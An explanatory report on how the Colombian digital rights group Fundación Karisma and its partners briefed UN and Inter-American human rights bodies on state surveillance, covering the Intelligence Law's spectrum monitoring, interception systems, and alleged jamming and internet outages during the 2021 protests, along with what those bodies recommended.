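# Fundación Karisma's submissions on technology to UN and Inter-American human rights bodies

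## Karisma, the international bodies and why it writes to them

Fundación Karisma is a digital rights organisation in Bogotá. Since the early 2010s it has reported to United Nations and Inter-American human rights bodies on how the Colombian state uses technology to watch, identify and classify people. Privacy International dates its founding to 2003 and describes its work as legal and technological activism in coalition with others. In a farewell letter in the 2023 annual report (Fundación Karisma, 2024), its director, Carolina Botero, recalled that her father, Héctor Botero, had led its creation as a small local body for education through technology, and that in 2014 they began to turn it towards digital rights. Karisma also runs a laboratory, K+Lab, whose engineers examine government websites and apps for security flaws. OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, reports on its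 partner page *Fundación Karisma* that the organisation won an Index on Censorship award in 2019. Catalina Moreno Arocha and Juan Diego Castañeda took over as co-directors in February 2024, and the staff list for that year has 39 names.

Two partners, Dejusticia and Privacy International, sign many of the submissions. Dejusticia is a Bogotá centre of lawyers and social scientists that does research and litigates. Privacy International is a London charity that campaigns against surveillance, and Karisma belongs to its international network. Karisma also lists Privacy International as a donor of project money in 2023 and 2024, without giving the amount.

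### The DAS scandal and the Intelligence Law

Much of what Karisma reports to these bodies goes back to the Administrative Department of Security (DAS), a civilian intelligence service that answered directly to the president. In February 2009 the magazine *Semana* revealed that DAS agents had been illegally intercepting the communications of Supreme Court judges, journalists, opposition politicians and human rights defenders. The agency is estimated to have had about 600 public figures under surveillance. Courts later convicted two of its former directors over the spying. The government disbanded the DAS in October 2011 and set up a smaller National Intelligence Directorate.

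Colombia still had no valid statute on intelligence. Congress had passed one in March 2009, weeks after the revelations, but the Constitutional Court struck it down the next year because Congress had used the procedure for ordinary laws. Laws that regulate fundamental rights must be statutory laws, which need an absolute majority in both chambers and review by the Constitutional Court before the president signs them. The second attempt met these requirements and became Statutory Law 1621, the Intelligence Law, in April 2013. Karisma and its partners have criticised it ever since, above all for permitting spectrum monitoring without defining it. As a statutory law, it is also hard to amend.

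### What each body can do

Five channels matter here. They differ most in who takes the decision and in what Colombia must do afterwards.

| Channel | Who decides | What an organisation may file | What comes out | Does it bind Colombia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Periodic Review (UPR) | Other UN member states | A stakeholder submission | Recommendations | No. Colombia "supports" or merely "notes" each one |
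| Human Rights Committee | 18 independent experts, elected by the states that have joined the Covenant | Suggestions for the list of issues; a report before the review; complaints on behalf of victims | Concluding observations; decisions on complaints | The Covenant does. The findings carry authority but lack the force of a judgment |
| UN special rapporteurs | One expert per subject, appointed by the Human Rights Council | Information on a case; material for a thematic report | Letters to governments; reports on visits and themes | No |
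| Inter-American Commission | Seven commissioners, elected by the Organization of American States | A petition; a request for urgent protective measures or for a thematic hearing | Hearings, reports, recommendations, referral of cases to the Court | Not as a judgment does, though the Court expects states to make a good-faith effort to comply |
| Inter-American Court | Seven judges, elected by the parties to the American Convention on Human Rights | An amicus brief | A judgment with orders | Yes, without appeal |

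The UPR and the Human Rights Committee are easy to confuse, since both reviewed Colombia in 2023. Under the heading of the UPR, Fundación Karisma told its readers that it had attended every session that year and put questions to the Committee, which has no part in the UPR. Submissions to the two need to be written differently. Committee members are mostly lawyers applying a treaty, and they can press a delegation on the wording of a statute. They also take suggestions from outside groups early, when they are choosing their questions. In *Colombia's compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, Fundación Karisma and Privacy International suggested questions on welfare data, the surveillance of human rights defenders and biometric identification.

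Special rapporteurs can act faster than either, because they can write to a government without waiting for a scheduled review. But they can visit a country only if its government lets them in, and one coalition complained in 2023 that Colombia had received none of the 17 UN experts who had asked to come since 2018. Karisma has mostly reached rapporteurs in writing. Its *Informe de gestión* (2019), which covers 2018, lists comments to David Kaye, then the rapporteur on freedom of expression. Karisma can also take part when a rapporteur presents a report to the Human Rights Council. Only organisations with UN consultative status may speak there, which is one way large partners are useful. Karisma joined the *Joint oral statement* (2021) of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network with that status, in a debate with the rapporteur on peaceful assembly.

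The Inter-American Commission is the most flexible of the five. Karisma has raised concerns with it at hearings and by letter, neither of which required a victim or a lawsuit. At the Commission's hearings in Bogotá in February 2018, Karisma and other Latin American digital rights groups described how online violence against women affects their freedom of expression. *Impacto K Informe de gestión 2021* (Martínez, 2022) reports that three years later, when the Commission was preparing a visit to examine the state's response to mass protests, Karisma and others wrote to ask that it also cover abuses committed through technology.

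A case before the Inter-American Court takes far longer. Only the Commission or a state can bring one, and a petitioner must normally have exhausted domestic remedies first. Colombia ratified the American Convention in 1973 and accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1985. An organisation that does not represent the victims can only file an amicus brief, which the judges are free to ignore. Karisma joined Article 19, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Privacy International in filing the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2022) in a case over the surveillance of a Colombian lawyers' collective. The Court ruled against Colombia in late 2023.

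### One submission, from filing to adoption

The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) has the most steps, and the 2023 review of Colombia shows how much of a submission remains after them. In April 2023, Dejusticia, Fundación Karisma and Privacy International filed a joint stakeholder submission on privacy, *Informe de actor interesado*. It became joint submission number 15. UN rules limit joint submissions to 5,630 words, twice the limit for a single organisation.

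The UN human rights office (OHCHR) then condensed the 33 submissions it had received, on subjects from land reform to abortion, into its *Summary of stakeholders' submissions on Colombia* (2023), dated 22 August. The section on privacy is a single paragraph. It combines the submission from Karisma and its partners with three others that also said the army and other institutions were using open-source intelligence tools for indiscriminate surveillance, contrary to the requirements of legality, necessity and proportionality. OHCHR credits Karisma and its partners alone with one recommendation in the paragraph, that Colombia review its legal framework for surveillance, especially the Intelligence Law and the Police Code.

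The file's other two documents are a compilation of findings by UN bodies and the government's report, which the United Nations (2023) issued on 28 August.

The review took place in Geneva on 7 November. Organisations may watch but not speak. The United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights counted 82 countries that made recommendations, and Colombian human rights groups put the number of recommendations at more than 250 in their statement *Colombia pasó al tablero en derechos humanos* (2023). The states share 140 minutes, so each of the 82 had less than two minutes to cover all the subjects it wished to raise.

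With so little time, delegations can easily leave out a topic that no organisation has pressed on them beforehand, as happened with privacy in 2013. In *Right to Privacy* (2018), a factsheet for the previous review, a coalition of Colombian civil society groups pointed out that the 2013 recommendations did not mention privacy in connection with data protection or communications surveillance, although the Human Rights Committee had raised illegal surveillance in 2010 and did so again in 2016. The coalition therefore asked for new, specific recommendations. Karisma had joined the coalition ahead of the 2018 review, as Privacy International's *The Right to Privacy in Colombia* (2018) records. The coalition published its factsheets in Spanish and English.

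After the session, a working group of the Council lists all the recommendations in a report. For Colombia this was the UN Human Rights Council's *Informe del Grupo de Trabajo sobre el Examen Periódico Universal* (2023), issued on 29 December. The government must then state whether it "supports" each recommendation, which amounts to a political promise, or "notes" it, which is a polite refusal. Finally, the Council adopts the report in a plenary session, where organisations with consultative status can speak briefly. Colombia's report went to the session of 26 February to 5 April 2024. Adoption closes the record of the review but does not make any recommendation binding. Until the next cycle, only the government and its critics keep track of what was promised.

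### The rank of treaties in Colombian law

The bodies' unenforceable findings matter more because human rights treaties have high standing in Colombian courts. The three organisations' 2017 submission cites Article 92 of the Constitution for this standing, but the rule on treaties is in Article 93. Article 92 allows anyone to ask for criminal or disciplinary sanctions against public officials.

Article 93 originally had two parts, and later amendments added a passage on the International Criminal Court. Under the first part, a ratified treaty prevails in domestic law if it recognises human rights and forbids limiting them during a state of emergency. Under the second, judges must interpret the rights in the Constitution in line with the human rights treaties Colombia has ratified.

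The second part probably matters more for privacy. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 11 of the American Convention protect privacy, but neither treaty includes it among the rights that a state may never suspend. Read literally, then, the first part does not make the privacy clauses prevail. Under the second part, they guide the interpretation of Article 15 of the Constitution, which protects private life, correspondence and personal data. The Constitutional Court also held in 2000 that the case law of the international bodies charged with interpreting these treaties is a relevant criterion for interpreting constitutional rights.

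Litigants in Colombia can use a finding of the Human Rights Committee as a legal argument, even though no one can enforce it directly. A UPR recommendation is less useful in court because it is a request from another government, not an interpretation of a treaty. The American Convention directly obliges Colombia to comply with judgments of the Inter-American Court.

### What Karisma says the work is for

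In its 2023 annual report, Fundación Karisma says its work in global forums is meant to influence international instruments, studies and special procedures. This is the closest its annual reports come to a detailed argument for writing to human rights bodies. In her farewell letter, Botero wrote that she had wanted the organisation to have a regional and international voice. The forums she named were the OECD, UNESCO, the World Intellectual Property Organization and the UN talks on cybersecurity and cybercrime, none of which is a human rights body. The more modest aim in the 2018 report was to draw the Inter-American Commission's attention to online violence against women and to connect those affected with people who could act.

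In December 2023, Karisma urged the UN working group on information and communication technologies to bring human rights into cybersecurity policy, because people suffer the consequences of attacks (*Declaración de Karisma para la sexta sesión sustantiva de OEWG-ONU*). In another statement to the same group, it argued that civil society can present cases and arguments that other participants usually would not. That reasoning fits the submissions on surveillance well, because a government is unlikely to volunteer evidence against its own intelligence services.

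Work before human rights bodies is a small part of what Karisma does. The 2023 report lists 29 pieces of advocacy: nine under legislation, six under litigation, six under regulation and eight under international organisations. Of those eight, only the UPR concerns a human rights body, and the rest deal with copyright, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and cybercrime. The report also lists 18 research projects, including a study of cyber-patrolling and open-source intelligence, the practice at issue in that year's submission.

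These counts of entries are a poor measure of effort. The single UPR entry covers a report with an alliance of 588 platforms, networks and organisations, the work with Dejusticia and Privacy International, and a further "shadow report". Some items are also listed under odd headings (a World Intellectual Property Organization committee appears under regulation). Karisma does not publish the hours or money that its submissions take. Its accounts for 2023 and 2024 don't show them either, because they divide income by source and spending between its own operations and projects.

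Karisma's income fell from about $960,000 in 2023 to $727,000 in 2024. Core funding, which donors do not tie to a project, dropped to 9.8 percent of the total. *Informe de gestión 2024* (Castañeda, Moreno Arocha and Rodríguez) compares this with 20.4 percent the year before, but Karisma had earlier published that figure for 2022. It had reported 46.3 percent for 2023, which makes the fall much steeper.

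In the same report, Castañeda and colleagues write that change happens when people and communities adopt better practices, or when advocates persuade decision-makers "such as Congress, the executive or judges". They name no international body. The three advocacy efforts they describe all took place in Colombia: a bill on digital gender violence, a reform of the Intelligence Law, and an agreement with the riot police to publish data on their interventions. But the Inter-American Court had ordered the intelligence reform, and the UN human rights office worked on the draft alongside Karisma. The same office had mediated the police reform talks at which the riot police first disclosed their database.

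## 2012 to 2018: communications surveillance before the UN

Other organisations raised the internet at Colombia's Universal Periodic Review before Karisma did. For the 2013 review, the submission on the subject came from the Association for Progressive Communications and Colnodo, a Colombian association founded in 1994 to link social organisations through low-cost networks. Their *Joint Submission on Internet-related Human Rights Issues in Colombia*, dated 2 October 2012, covers violence against women online and the "Lleras Law", a copyright statute that Congress had hurried through that year. The two organisations warned that someone who copied a CD for a friend could go to jail, and that internet providers could cut off a customer's connection. Privacy comes up once, in a senator's objection to the same law. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in January 2013, before the review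 took place.

The review came at a bad time for raising concerns about surveillance, and the states' recommendations did not mention the subject. The president signed the Intelligence Law only in the month of the review, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the United States began in June, after the states had made their recommendations.

### A hearing in Washington

Karisma's early approach to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR) was also about the internet in general. With five other groups, it signed CELE's *Solicitud de audiencia* (2014), a request for a thematic hearing. CELE is a centre for freedom of expression at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires. The other four groups were APC, Derechos Digitales of Chile, the Association for Civil Rights of Argentina, and the Center for Technology and Society at Brazil's Getulio Vargas Foundation.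 The request is undated, but the IACHR (2014) accepted requests for the relevant session only from 31 July to 13 August 2014.

The six groups argued that UN bodies had been debating the internet for at least five years, while in the Inter-American system only the special rapporteur on freedom of expression had addressed it. On surveillance, they wrote that states could now watch whole populations cheaply and without a court order, and were making companies store data they would not otherwise keep. Their examples were the US National Security Agency and a Chilean bill that would have made internet cafés register their customers. The request's Colombian examples concern copyright, education and access for blind readers, and it does not mention the DAS scandal or the Intelligence Law.

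The Commission granted the hearing and scheduled it for 28 October 2014, listing Karisma among the participants (IACHR, 2014). It was one of 53 public hearings in that session (CIDH, 2015; CIDH is the Commission's Spanish acronym). Bertoni (2014), in *The IACHR hold a hearing in which it heard about the impact*, described it as the Commission's first hearing on the internet's effect on human rights. Bertoni directed CELE and had previously been the Commission's rapporteur on freedom of expression.

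The six had 45 minutes. According to Florencia Roveri, who covered the hearing for APC's news service, Claudio Ruiz of Derechos Digitales spoke on privacy and surveillance. Carolina Botero of Karisma spoke on copyright, including the case of Diego Gómez, a Colombian biology student who had posted someone else's thesis online. Botero wrote afterwards in the newsletter Digital Rights LAC that Gómez faced up to eight years in prison.

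The groups asked the Commission to study the internet and human rights, set out how states should apply the American Convention to the internet, raise the subject on country visits, and seek a resolution from the Organization of American States. Edison Lanza, the new rapporteur on freedom of expression, predicted that the hearing would be a milestone and asked which topics should come first. No state was listed as a participant, so Colombia did not have to respond.

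### The Human Rights Committee in 2016

Karisma developed its specific case against Colombian surveillance with Dejusticia and Privacy International. The three groups briefed the Human Rights Committee in 2015, before it drew up its list of issues. In April 2016 the Committee asked Colombia how the investigations into the DAS were going, and whether anyone had complained of illegal surveillance by military, police or civilian bodies. The government replied in August without addressing either point.

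Dejusticia, Karisma and Privacy International's *Submission in advance of the consideration of the periodic report of Colombia* (2016) pointed out these gaps to the Committee in September. The three organisations wrote that where the government had answered, it had described the law but not how it was applied. On oversight, for example, the government cited the inspectors inside each intelligence service, who report in confidence to ministers, but gave no information about the congressional commission that was supposed to supervise the services from outside. The commission had met the agencies in March 2016 to agree on security rules for handling their reports. Three years after the Intelligence Law had come into force, those rules were still unfinished, so the commission could not do all of its work.

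The organisations also had a new case, reported by *The Intercept* in January 2016, in which the police were allegedly spying on Vicky Dávila, a journalist investigating claims that police cadets were involved in a prostitution ring.

The UN Human Rights Committee questioned Colombia at two meetings, on 19 and 20 October, and adopted its findings on 1 November. *Concluding observations on the seventh periodic report of Colombia* (2016) covers privacy in two paragraphs. Paragraph 32 raises concerns about the missing information on the DAS, allegations that the authorities had spied on journalists, spectrum monitoring and the new Police Code. Paragraph 33 gives the recommendations, which follow the organisations' requests closely in some places and not at all in others.

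| What the three organisations asked for | What the Committee recommended |
|---|---|
| Review the surveillance laws, notably the Intelligence Law and the Police Code | Ensure that the implementation of both laws complies with the Covenant |
| Carry out interception, including spectrum monitoring, only in line with legality, necessity and proportionality | The same test for any interference with privacy, "including interference via the electromagnetic spectrum" |
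| Investigate unlawful surveillance, punish those responsible, compensate victims, publish the results | Speed up the DAS investigations, investigate all other allegations, hold those responsible to account |
| Strengthen oversight, including the congressional commission | Nothing specific |
| Ensure that police procedures under the new code respect privacy | Covered by the recommendation on implementation |
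| Disclose which surveillance technologies the agencies use | Nothing |

The first row matters most because a state can tell the Committee that it implements a law properly without changing it, whereas a review might have led to an amendment. The Committee also did not address data retention or the national phone registry. The organisations had described both at some length but had asked for nothing about them in their conclusions, which probably made the Committee less likely to address them.

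### "Monitoring is not intercepting"

In September 2017, Dejusticia, Karisma and Privacy International made the argument to other governments in a stakeholder submission for Colombia's 2018 UPR. The submission focused on how the Intelligence Law treats spectrum monitoring.

The argument begins with Article 15 of the Constitution, under which the state may intercept private communications only by judicial order and in the cases that the law lays down. In criminal cases the Attorney General's Office orders the interception, and a judge reviews it within 36 hours afterwards. Castañeda and Toledo (2016), in *Examining Internet Freedom in Latin America*, a country report that the two Karisma researchers wrote for APC, explain that only searches of databases need a judge's approval in advance. (Karisma's 2018 factsheet for the UPR is wrong on this point: it has a judge authorising all surveillance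 of communications in criminal investigations.)

Intelligence agencies have no power to intercept communications, but Article 17 of the Intelligence Law lets them monitor the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of radio frequencies that carries mobile calls, text messages and wireless data. Under the article, this monitoring does not count as interception, so the rules on interception do not apply. The agency's director can authorise the monitoring, and no judge reviews it before or after.

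The law does not define monitoring or limit it to something narrow, such as looking for unlicensed transmitters. As Dejusticia, Karisma and Privacy International had pointed out to the Committee, it could include filtering and analysing e-mails, texts and calls as they pass through the air. The permitted purposes are also broad, and under Article 4 they include protecting the country's natural resources and economic interests.

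The government had a serious answer, because the Constitutional Court had upheld the provision in 2012 when it reviewed the bill (ruling C-540). The Court described monitoring as random and indiscriminate tracking that captures communications only incidentally, and concluded that "monitoring is not intercepting." Article 17 also keeps the interception of private calls and data subject to the Constitution and the Code of Criminal Procedure.

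That safeguard depends on the distinction between monitoring and interception, which the law leaves unclear. Castañeda and Toledo saw no reason why capturing a communication, and learning from it about a threat to the nation, would not count as intercepting it. For the three organisations, anyone who collects or takes custody of a communication in transit has intercepted it, whatever the law calls the procedure. They also pointed to the government's admission, in its replies of August 2016, that monitoring may pick up information that intelligence work does not need. If so, monitoring interferes with the privacy of people in whom the agencies have no interest, and it must pass the test of legality, necessity and proportionality.

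The organisations' argument seems stronger on this point. The Court treated the fact that monitoring is untargeted as a reason to place it outside the rules on interception. Under human rights law, this makes monitoring harder to justify, since the state can hardly show that it needed to capture the messages of people it had no reason to suspect. The UN Human Rights Committee was more guarded and said only that monitoring "could result" in interceptions without a rigorous assessment. Some caution was justified because little was known about how the agencies used Article 17. In early 2016, Castañeda and Toledo knew of no case in which a court had been asked how far the power extends or whether it covers the internet.

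### Public space in the Police Code

The partners based a second legal argument on three articles of the new Police Code, Law 1801 of 2016. Article 32 ties privacy to an exclusive area and does not count movable property in public space as a private place. Read literally, it leaves a car in the street or a phone in a café unprotected. Article 139 lists the electromagnetic spectrum as public space, along with parks, squares and the subsoil. Under Article 237, information captured in public space by video systems or other technological devices is public and freely accessible. The partners concluded that the code might remove privacy protection from communications that travel through the spectrum.

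This second argument is weaker. Article 237 makes an exception for information that the law protects as confidential. The 2016 submission reproduces the exception in a Spanish footnote but omits it from the English paraphrase in the main text. An ordinary statute such as the Police Code also cannot override Article 15 of the Constitution. Article 139 has a more innocent explanation too, since Article 75 of the Constitution already makes the spectrum a public good under state control. Public ownership of the spectrum does not give the police a right to the messages it carries, though someone might use a badly drafted code to claim that it does.

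The UN Human Rights Committee accepted the argument nonetheless. It objected that the code treats all information gathered in public areas as public and freely accessible, and it also left out the exception. The Committee does not name its sources, and it had long been concerned about illegal surveillance, so most of paragraph 32 could have come from elsewhere. But the code became law only after the Committee had sent its list of issues. The shared omission is the best sign that the Committee worked from the organisations' text, or from another text with the same omission.

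### What the agencies had bought

The 2017 submission also described the equipment behind these powers. Most of this evidence came from *Shadow State*, an investigation that Privacy International had published in 2015. It covered three interception systems:

- Esperanza, which the Attorney General's Office runs for criminal investigations. It connects to the phone companies, and officials request the lines they want to intercept.
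- PUMA, a police platform whose probes copy traffic directly from the networks. The companies do not have to act on each request, and the police can collect far more than the calls of a named suspect.
- A recording system that belonged to the police intelligence directorate, a body with no legal power to intercept.

*Shadow State* also reported purchases of fake mobile base stations. These devices imitate phone masts, so nearby phones connect to them and transmit their identifying numbers. The operator can then find out which phones are present in a street or at a demonstration.

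This kind of evidence shows what agencies bought and what the equipment could do more clearly than it shows whom they used it against. However, Karisma's factsheet for the Coalition of civil society coordination groups and organisations for the UPR Colombia reports that the Attorney General deactivated the PUMA platform in 2013 because it was unclear whether the police were managing it lawfully.

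The evidence on spyware came from a July 2015 leak of internal e-mails from Hacking Team, an Italian company whose software takes control of a phone or computer and reads what is stored on it. According to the factsheet, the e-mails showed the Colombian police negotiating to buy the software. The police denied any commercial relationship with Hacking Team and acknowledged only a contract with Robotec, a Colombian distributor of its products. This left open whether they had obtained the spyware through Robotec.

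The factsheet's examples of actual abuse came from older cases and from the army. Anti-kidnapping units had illegally tapped the phone lines of Asfaddes, an association of families of the disappeared, almost 2,000 times, and two of its members were disappeared, allegedly by paramilitaries. In 2014 the press exposed Andrómeda, a cover operation in which military intelligence spied on the digital communications of politicians and journalists connected with the peace talks in Havana.

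### Phone records and the handset registry

Colombia also requires phone companies to keep data on all their customers, not only suspects, for five years. Decree 1704 of 2012 imposes this duty for criminal investigations, and the Intelligence Law imposes it for the intelligence agencies. Records of who called whom, when and from where can reveal a person's habits and contacts, and Karisma argues in its factsheet that in bulk they may be more intrusive than the content of the calls. Karisma also says the duty covers internet data, though Castañeda and Toledo had found the rules unclear on that.

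In February 2016 Colombia's highest administrative court, the Council of State, struck the words "or other competent authorities" from the decree, so that only prosecutors could demand subscriber data. Dejusticia, Karisma and Privacy International told the Committee about the ruling and noted that it did not affect data retention for intelligence purposes.

The phone registry was the part of the evidence that Karisma had analysed itself. The telecommunications regulator set it up in 2011 to combat mobile phone theft. It links each handset's serial number (the IMEI) to a SIM card and to the owner's name, identity number and address, and phone companies must check the identity against official or financial databases. Blocking stolen phones requires only a list of those phones, but the registry covers all owners, and administrative, police and judicial authorities could consult it without giving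 a reason. It also makes other surveillance tools more powerful. A fake base station by itself collects numbers, but an operator with access to the registry can match them to names and addresses.

### Ten recommendations and no answer

The 2017 submission ended with ten recommendations to Colombia. The first was to review the surveillance laws, which the organisations had also asked of the Committee in 2016 and would ask again in 2023. Karisma's factsheet for the coalition cut the list to four blunter demands. It called for surveillance rules that comply with the Covenant, the repeal of data retention, and the repeal of the Police Code's provisions on privacy, cameras and the spectrum. It also called on the state to purge old intelligence files, as the law already required, and to set up an independent control body that included civil society. Privacy International posted the factsheet on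 its website on 14 May 2018, four days after the review.

The partners later wrote that Colombia had received no specific recommendation on surveillance. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2018) confirms this. Delegations from 86 states spoke on 10 May, and none of the 211 recommendations Colombia received mentions privacy, surveillance, intelligence services or the protection of personal data. The closest is Azerbaijan's, that Colombia should continue bringing its human rights legislation into line with international standards. That could cover the Intelligence Law, but it is broad enough to cover almost anything else. Mexico did mention data, but it wanted Colombia to gather more, broken down by ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation among other things, to design better policies for marginalised groups.

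Colombia supported 183 recommendations and noted 28. In its reply, which the UN Human Rights Council issued on 30 August, the government explained most of these refusals. Many concerned treaties that it had not ratified, and it dismissed four, all from Venezuela, as inaccurate and one-sided. No state had made a recommendation on surveillance.

Most delegations focused on the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas and the killing of community leaders. More than two dozen recommendations dealt with the protection of human rights defenders, and about a dozen with human trafficking. The Asfaddes case, in which the army had tapped the phones of people who then disappeared, could have linked surveillance to the protection of defenders, but no delegation made that connection. Germany and Brazil had sponsored the UN General Assembly's 2013 resolution on privacy in the digital age, but Germany's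 recommendations were on impunity, the protection of defenders and the ratification of treaties, and Brazil's were on maternal mortality and the prevention of torture.

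## 2019 to 2026: protests, internet outages and intelligence files in the Inter-American system

Colombia's national strike began on 28 April 2021 and lasted into June. According to the Inter-American Commission's follow-up report on the strike, *Segundo informe Seguimiento de recomendaciones* (CIDH, 2025), there was wide agreement that the causes included unequal wealth, violence, impunity and discrimination. Karisma reported more than 50 killings and over 1,000 arbitrary arrests in the first month. Much of the evidence of police violence reached the public through social media, where the security forces also responded.

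### Cyber-patrolling and "digital terrorism"

The police had begun cyber-patrolling under a 2015 resolution, to look for threats to public safety online. In March 2020 they started using cyber-patrols to find what they considered disinformation about Covid-19, and in 2021 they applied them to the strike. By early June the security forces had issued more than ten reports listing posts they classed as false. On 6 and 7 May the defence minister, Diego Molano, and the heads of the armed forces and the police launched a campaign against "digital terrorism", their term for information they considered false. They complained of "attacks" by K-pop fans, who take over hashtags to change the conversation.

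In *Solicitar la incorporación de las violaciones de derechos humanos* (2021), a letter sent on 3 June, Fundación Karisma asked the Commission to look at technology during its visit five days later. Five other organisations supported the letter. Karisma argued that a state may not let information circulate only if the state judges it to be true. It also warned that the word "terrorism" could have legal consequences. Colombia's terrorism offence is broad, and prosecutors could use it against people who had organised a march or posted a video.

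Karisma wrote that cyber-patrolling would surely fail the test of legality, necessity and proportionality, but admitted that it did not know what the practice consisted of or who controlled it. This lack of information makes it hard to say how far the police were profiling users, but it supports Karisma's argument about legality, because a power to interfere with privacy needs rules that the public can read.

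The letter also covered an order to block two websites, one of which activists used to document the protests. The order came from the data protection authority, whose head the president appoints. Karisma conceded that the order might have been the result of clumsiness. In 2024 it gave the Commission more detail on what appears to be the same case. It said that the sites had carried leaked personal data of soldiers, and that most internet providers refused to block them, but two apparently complied while protests were going on.

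The Commission visited Colombia from 8 to 10 June and made 41 recommendations. It objected that the police were taking on fact-checking powers, and in recommendation 40 it called for an end to labelling posts as "false" or "true". In recommendation 39 it asked the state to regularly publish technical information on how the internet was working, so that people could check reports of outages. Karisma had raised both problems in its letter, which it described as adding to what other organisations and the media had already supplied, so the Commission may have heard the same points from several sources.

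### The outages in Cali

Cali, in the south-west, was one of the centres of the strike. On 4 and 5 May 2021, people in the districts of Siloé and Aguablanca, where there had been violent clashes with the police, reported that live broadcasts were cutting out and mobile data had stopped working. A photojournalist, Jahfrann, later described a day when Siloé had no signal for five hours and human rights workers had to use walkie-talkies. Jahfrann had also seen a motorised patrol with a large device and an antenna, but had no photograph of it.

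NetBlocks, a British group that monitors internet traffic, reported on 5 May that connectivity in Cali had dropped twice, by up to 25 percent. Karisma acknowledged that critics had questioned NetBlocks' methods, so it also consulted IODA, another monitoring system. IODA's graph dipped on the same two days, but IODA did not class the dips as outages. The data Karisma linked to also cover all of Colombia, so they are weak evidence of what happened in two districts of Cali.

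Movistar, whose network NetBlocks had singled out, said that thieves had taken a fibre-optic cable in Aguablanca and that the unrest had delayed repairs. Another provider, Emcali, reported normal service. The Ministry of Information Technologies and Communications (MinTIC) repeated the companies' statements but spoke of "acts of vandalism" instead of theft, and blamed the demonstrations for the delay. The head of the telecommunications regulator said it had received only a report of damaged infrastructure and would never order a shutdown.

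Karisma accepted that cable theft could reasonably explain the loss of fixed connections. But the complaints were mainly about Siloé and mobile phones, which Movistar had not mentioned, and no one had investigated why the phones had lost service.

### Jammers and the request for a hearing

On 15 August 2022 Karisma asked the Commission for a thematic hearing on internet access during protests. It filed the request, *Solicitud de audiencia sobre la protección a la libertad de expresión*, with the Center for Justice and International Law (CEJIL), which litigates in the Inter-American system, and ISUR, Rosario University's internet centre. President Gustavo Petro had taken office eight days earlier, and the organisations wanted the new government to understand the problem.

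They suspected that the security forces had used jammers. These devices fill radio frequencies with noise, so that phones nearby cannot pick out the real signal. The organisations had found several contracts on the state's procurement website and elsewhere:

- In 2014 the army bought two portable jammers with a range of up to 30 metres.
- In 2016 the police criminal investigation directorate bought six from Robotec, Hacking Team's Colombian distributor.
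- In 2017 army intelligence paid for the maintenance of several jammers, including one for military convoys.

The organisations knew most about purchases whose stated purpose was to stop explosive devices from going off, but the same equipment would work at a demonstration.

Portable jammers' short range is a problem for this theory. A jammer could cut off phones around a police line, which would fit the reports of phones failing where many officers were present, but it could hardly cut off a whole district for five hours.

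The organisations wrote that it was not certain that anyone had used jammers, and that faults in the social networks' own software might explain some complaints. Karisma had tried to take measurements during the strike but failed, because detecting a jammer requires special equipment close to the device, and no one could predict where the next one would be. The organisations therefore argued that the state had a duty to investigate. This is reasonable, since only the security forces know where they took their jammers.

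Their legal argument concerns the rules on jammers and does not depend on what happened in Cali. Under MinTIC's Resolution 2774 of 2013, the security forces may buy and use jammers for "reasons of security and general interest" if they justify the use internally and supply technical studies. (The Commission's report gives the number as 2274.) Resolution 1823 of 2018 loosened the rules further by letting state security bodies install jammers in open places in cases "related to public security". They do not need permission from the ministry or a judge, and no one keeps a register.

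The organisations objected to these rules on three grounds. First, the American Convention requires restrictions on expression to be set by law, and these are only ministerial resolutions. Second, "public security" is too vague a reason, because the Commission's rapporteur had rejected abstract appeals to national security. Third, Colombia has no independent body to check for abuse. The telecommunications regulator cannot supervise or punish anyone over internet access, and the National Spectrum Agency, which could investigate interference, is attached to MinTIC.

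They also asked the Commission to consider a test that the UN human rights office had published that year. Under the test, states should generally not interrupt internet access. Any exception needs a clear and public law, a legitimate aim, the least intrusive means, prior court authorisation, advance notice to the public and an effective remedy. Colombia's jammer rules fail the requirements for court authorisation and advance notice. A month earlier, Fundación Karisma (2022) had complained to the UN rapporteur on freedom of expression that the security forces could jam signals without accounting for it.

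The organisations asked to present up-to-date information to the Commission. They also wanted it to examine the lack of an investigation and the fact that the jammer rules were still in force, and to make concrete recommendations to Colombia. They did not explicitly ask it to call for the repeal of the two resolutions.

The organisations had requested the hearing for the Commission's 185th session, later in 2022, but it is unclear whether it took place. The Commission lists two hearings among the sources of its 2025 report, one on investigations into abuses during the strike and one on detained protesters. But the report covers only information received since January 2023, so it might not mention an earlier hearing.

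### An order from the Constitutional Court

The organisations' request refers in places to "the present tutela action", evidently because its drafters reused material from an earlier case. A *tutela* is a fast procedure in Colombian courts for protecting fundamental rights. Carolina Botero had brought the earlier case for Karisma in 2021, together with the heads of ISUR, FLIP (a press freedom foundation) and El Veinte (which defends freedom of expression). They sued the defence ministry, the army and the police, among others.

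Two courts in Cali ruled on the case in 2021. The Constitutional Court's *Sentencia T-372 de 2023* overturned the outcome on 20 September 2023. According to MinTIC, the court gave it five days to answer the public's questions about the outages and the alleged use of jammers. The court also called on the authorities to guarantee internet access whenever people exercise their right to protest. Karisma and its partners thereby obtained a binding order with a deadline, which the Commission could not give them.

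The ministry completed its investigation on 15 March 2024. In Resolution 828, it concluded that internet service had failed in Cali between 3 and 10 May 2021 because of power cuts, public disorder and vandalism, and it found no deliberate blocking or interference. Two months later, El Veinte told the Commission that organisations had received no information about compliance with the ruling.

The power cuts could explain the failures that cable theft could not, because residents of Siloé had reported them at the time and a power cut can put mobile masts out of action. But the state gave the Commission no information about its use of jammers. The ministry's explanation may well be right for most of the outages without ruling out that officers also jammed phones at particular places.

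### The Commission's follow-up in 2025

The Commission first assessed its recommendations on the internet in September 2025, more than four years after the visit. Its first follow-up report, in January 2023, covered 28 of the 41 recommendations but not these. After that report, Karisma took part in the Commission's meetings with civil society and answered its questionnaire on 20 May 2024. That answer is the most recent Karisma filing among the sources the Commission lists.

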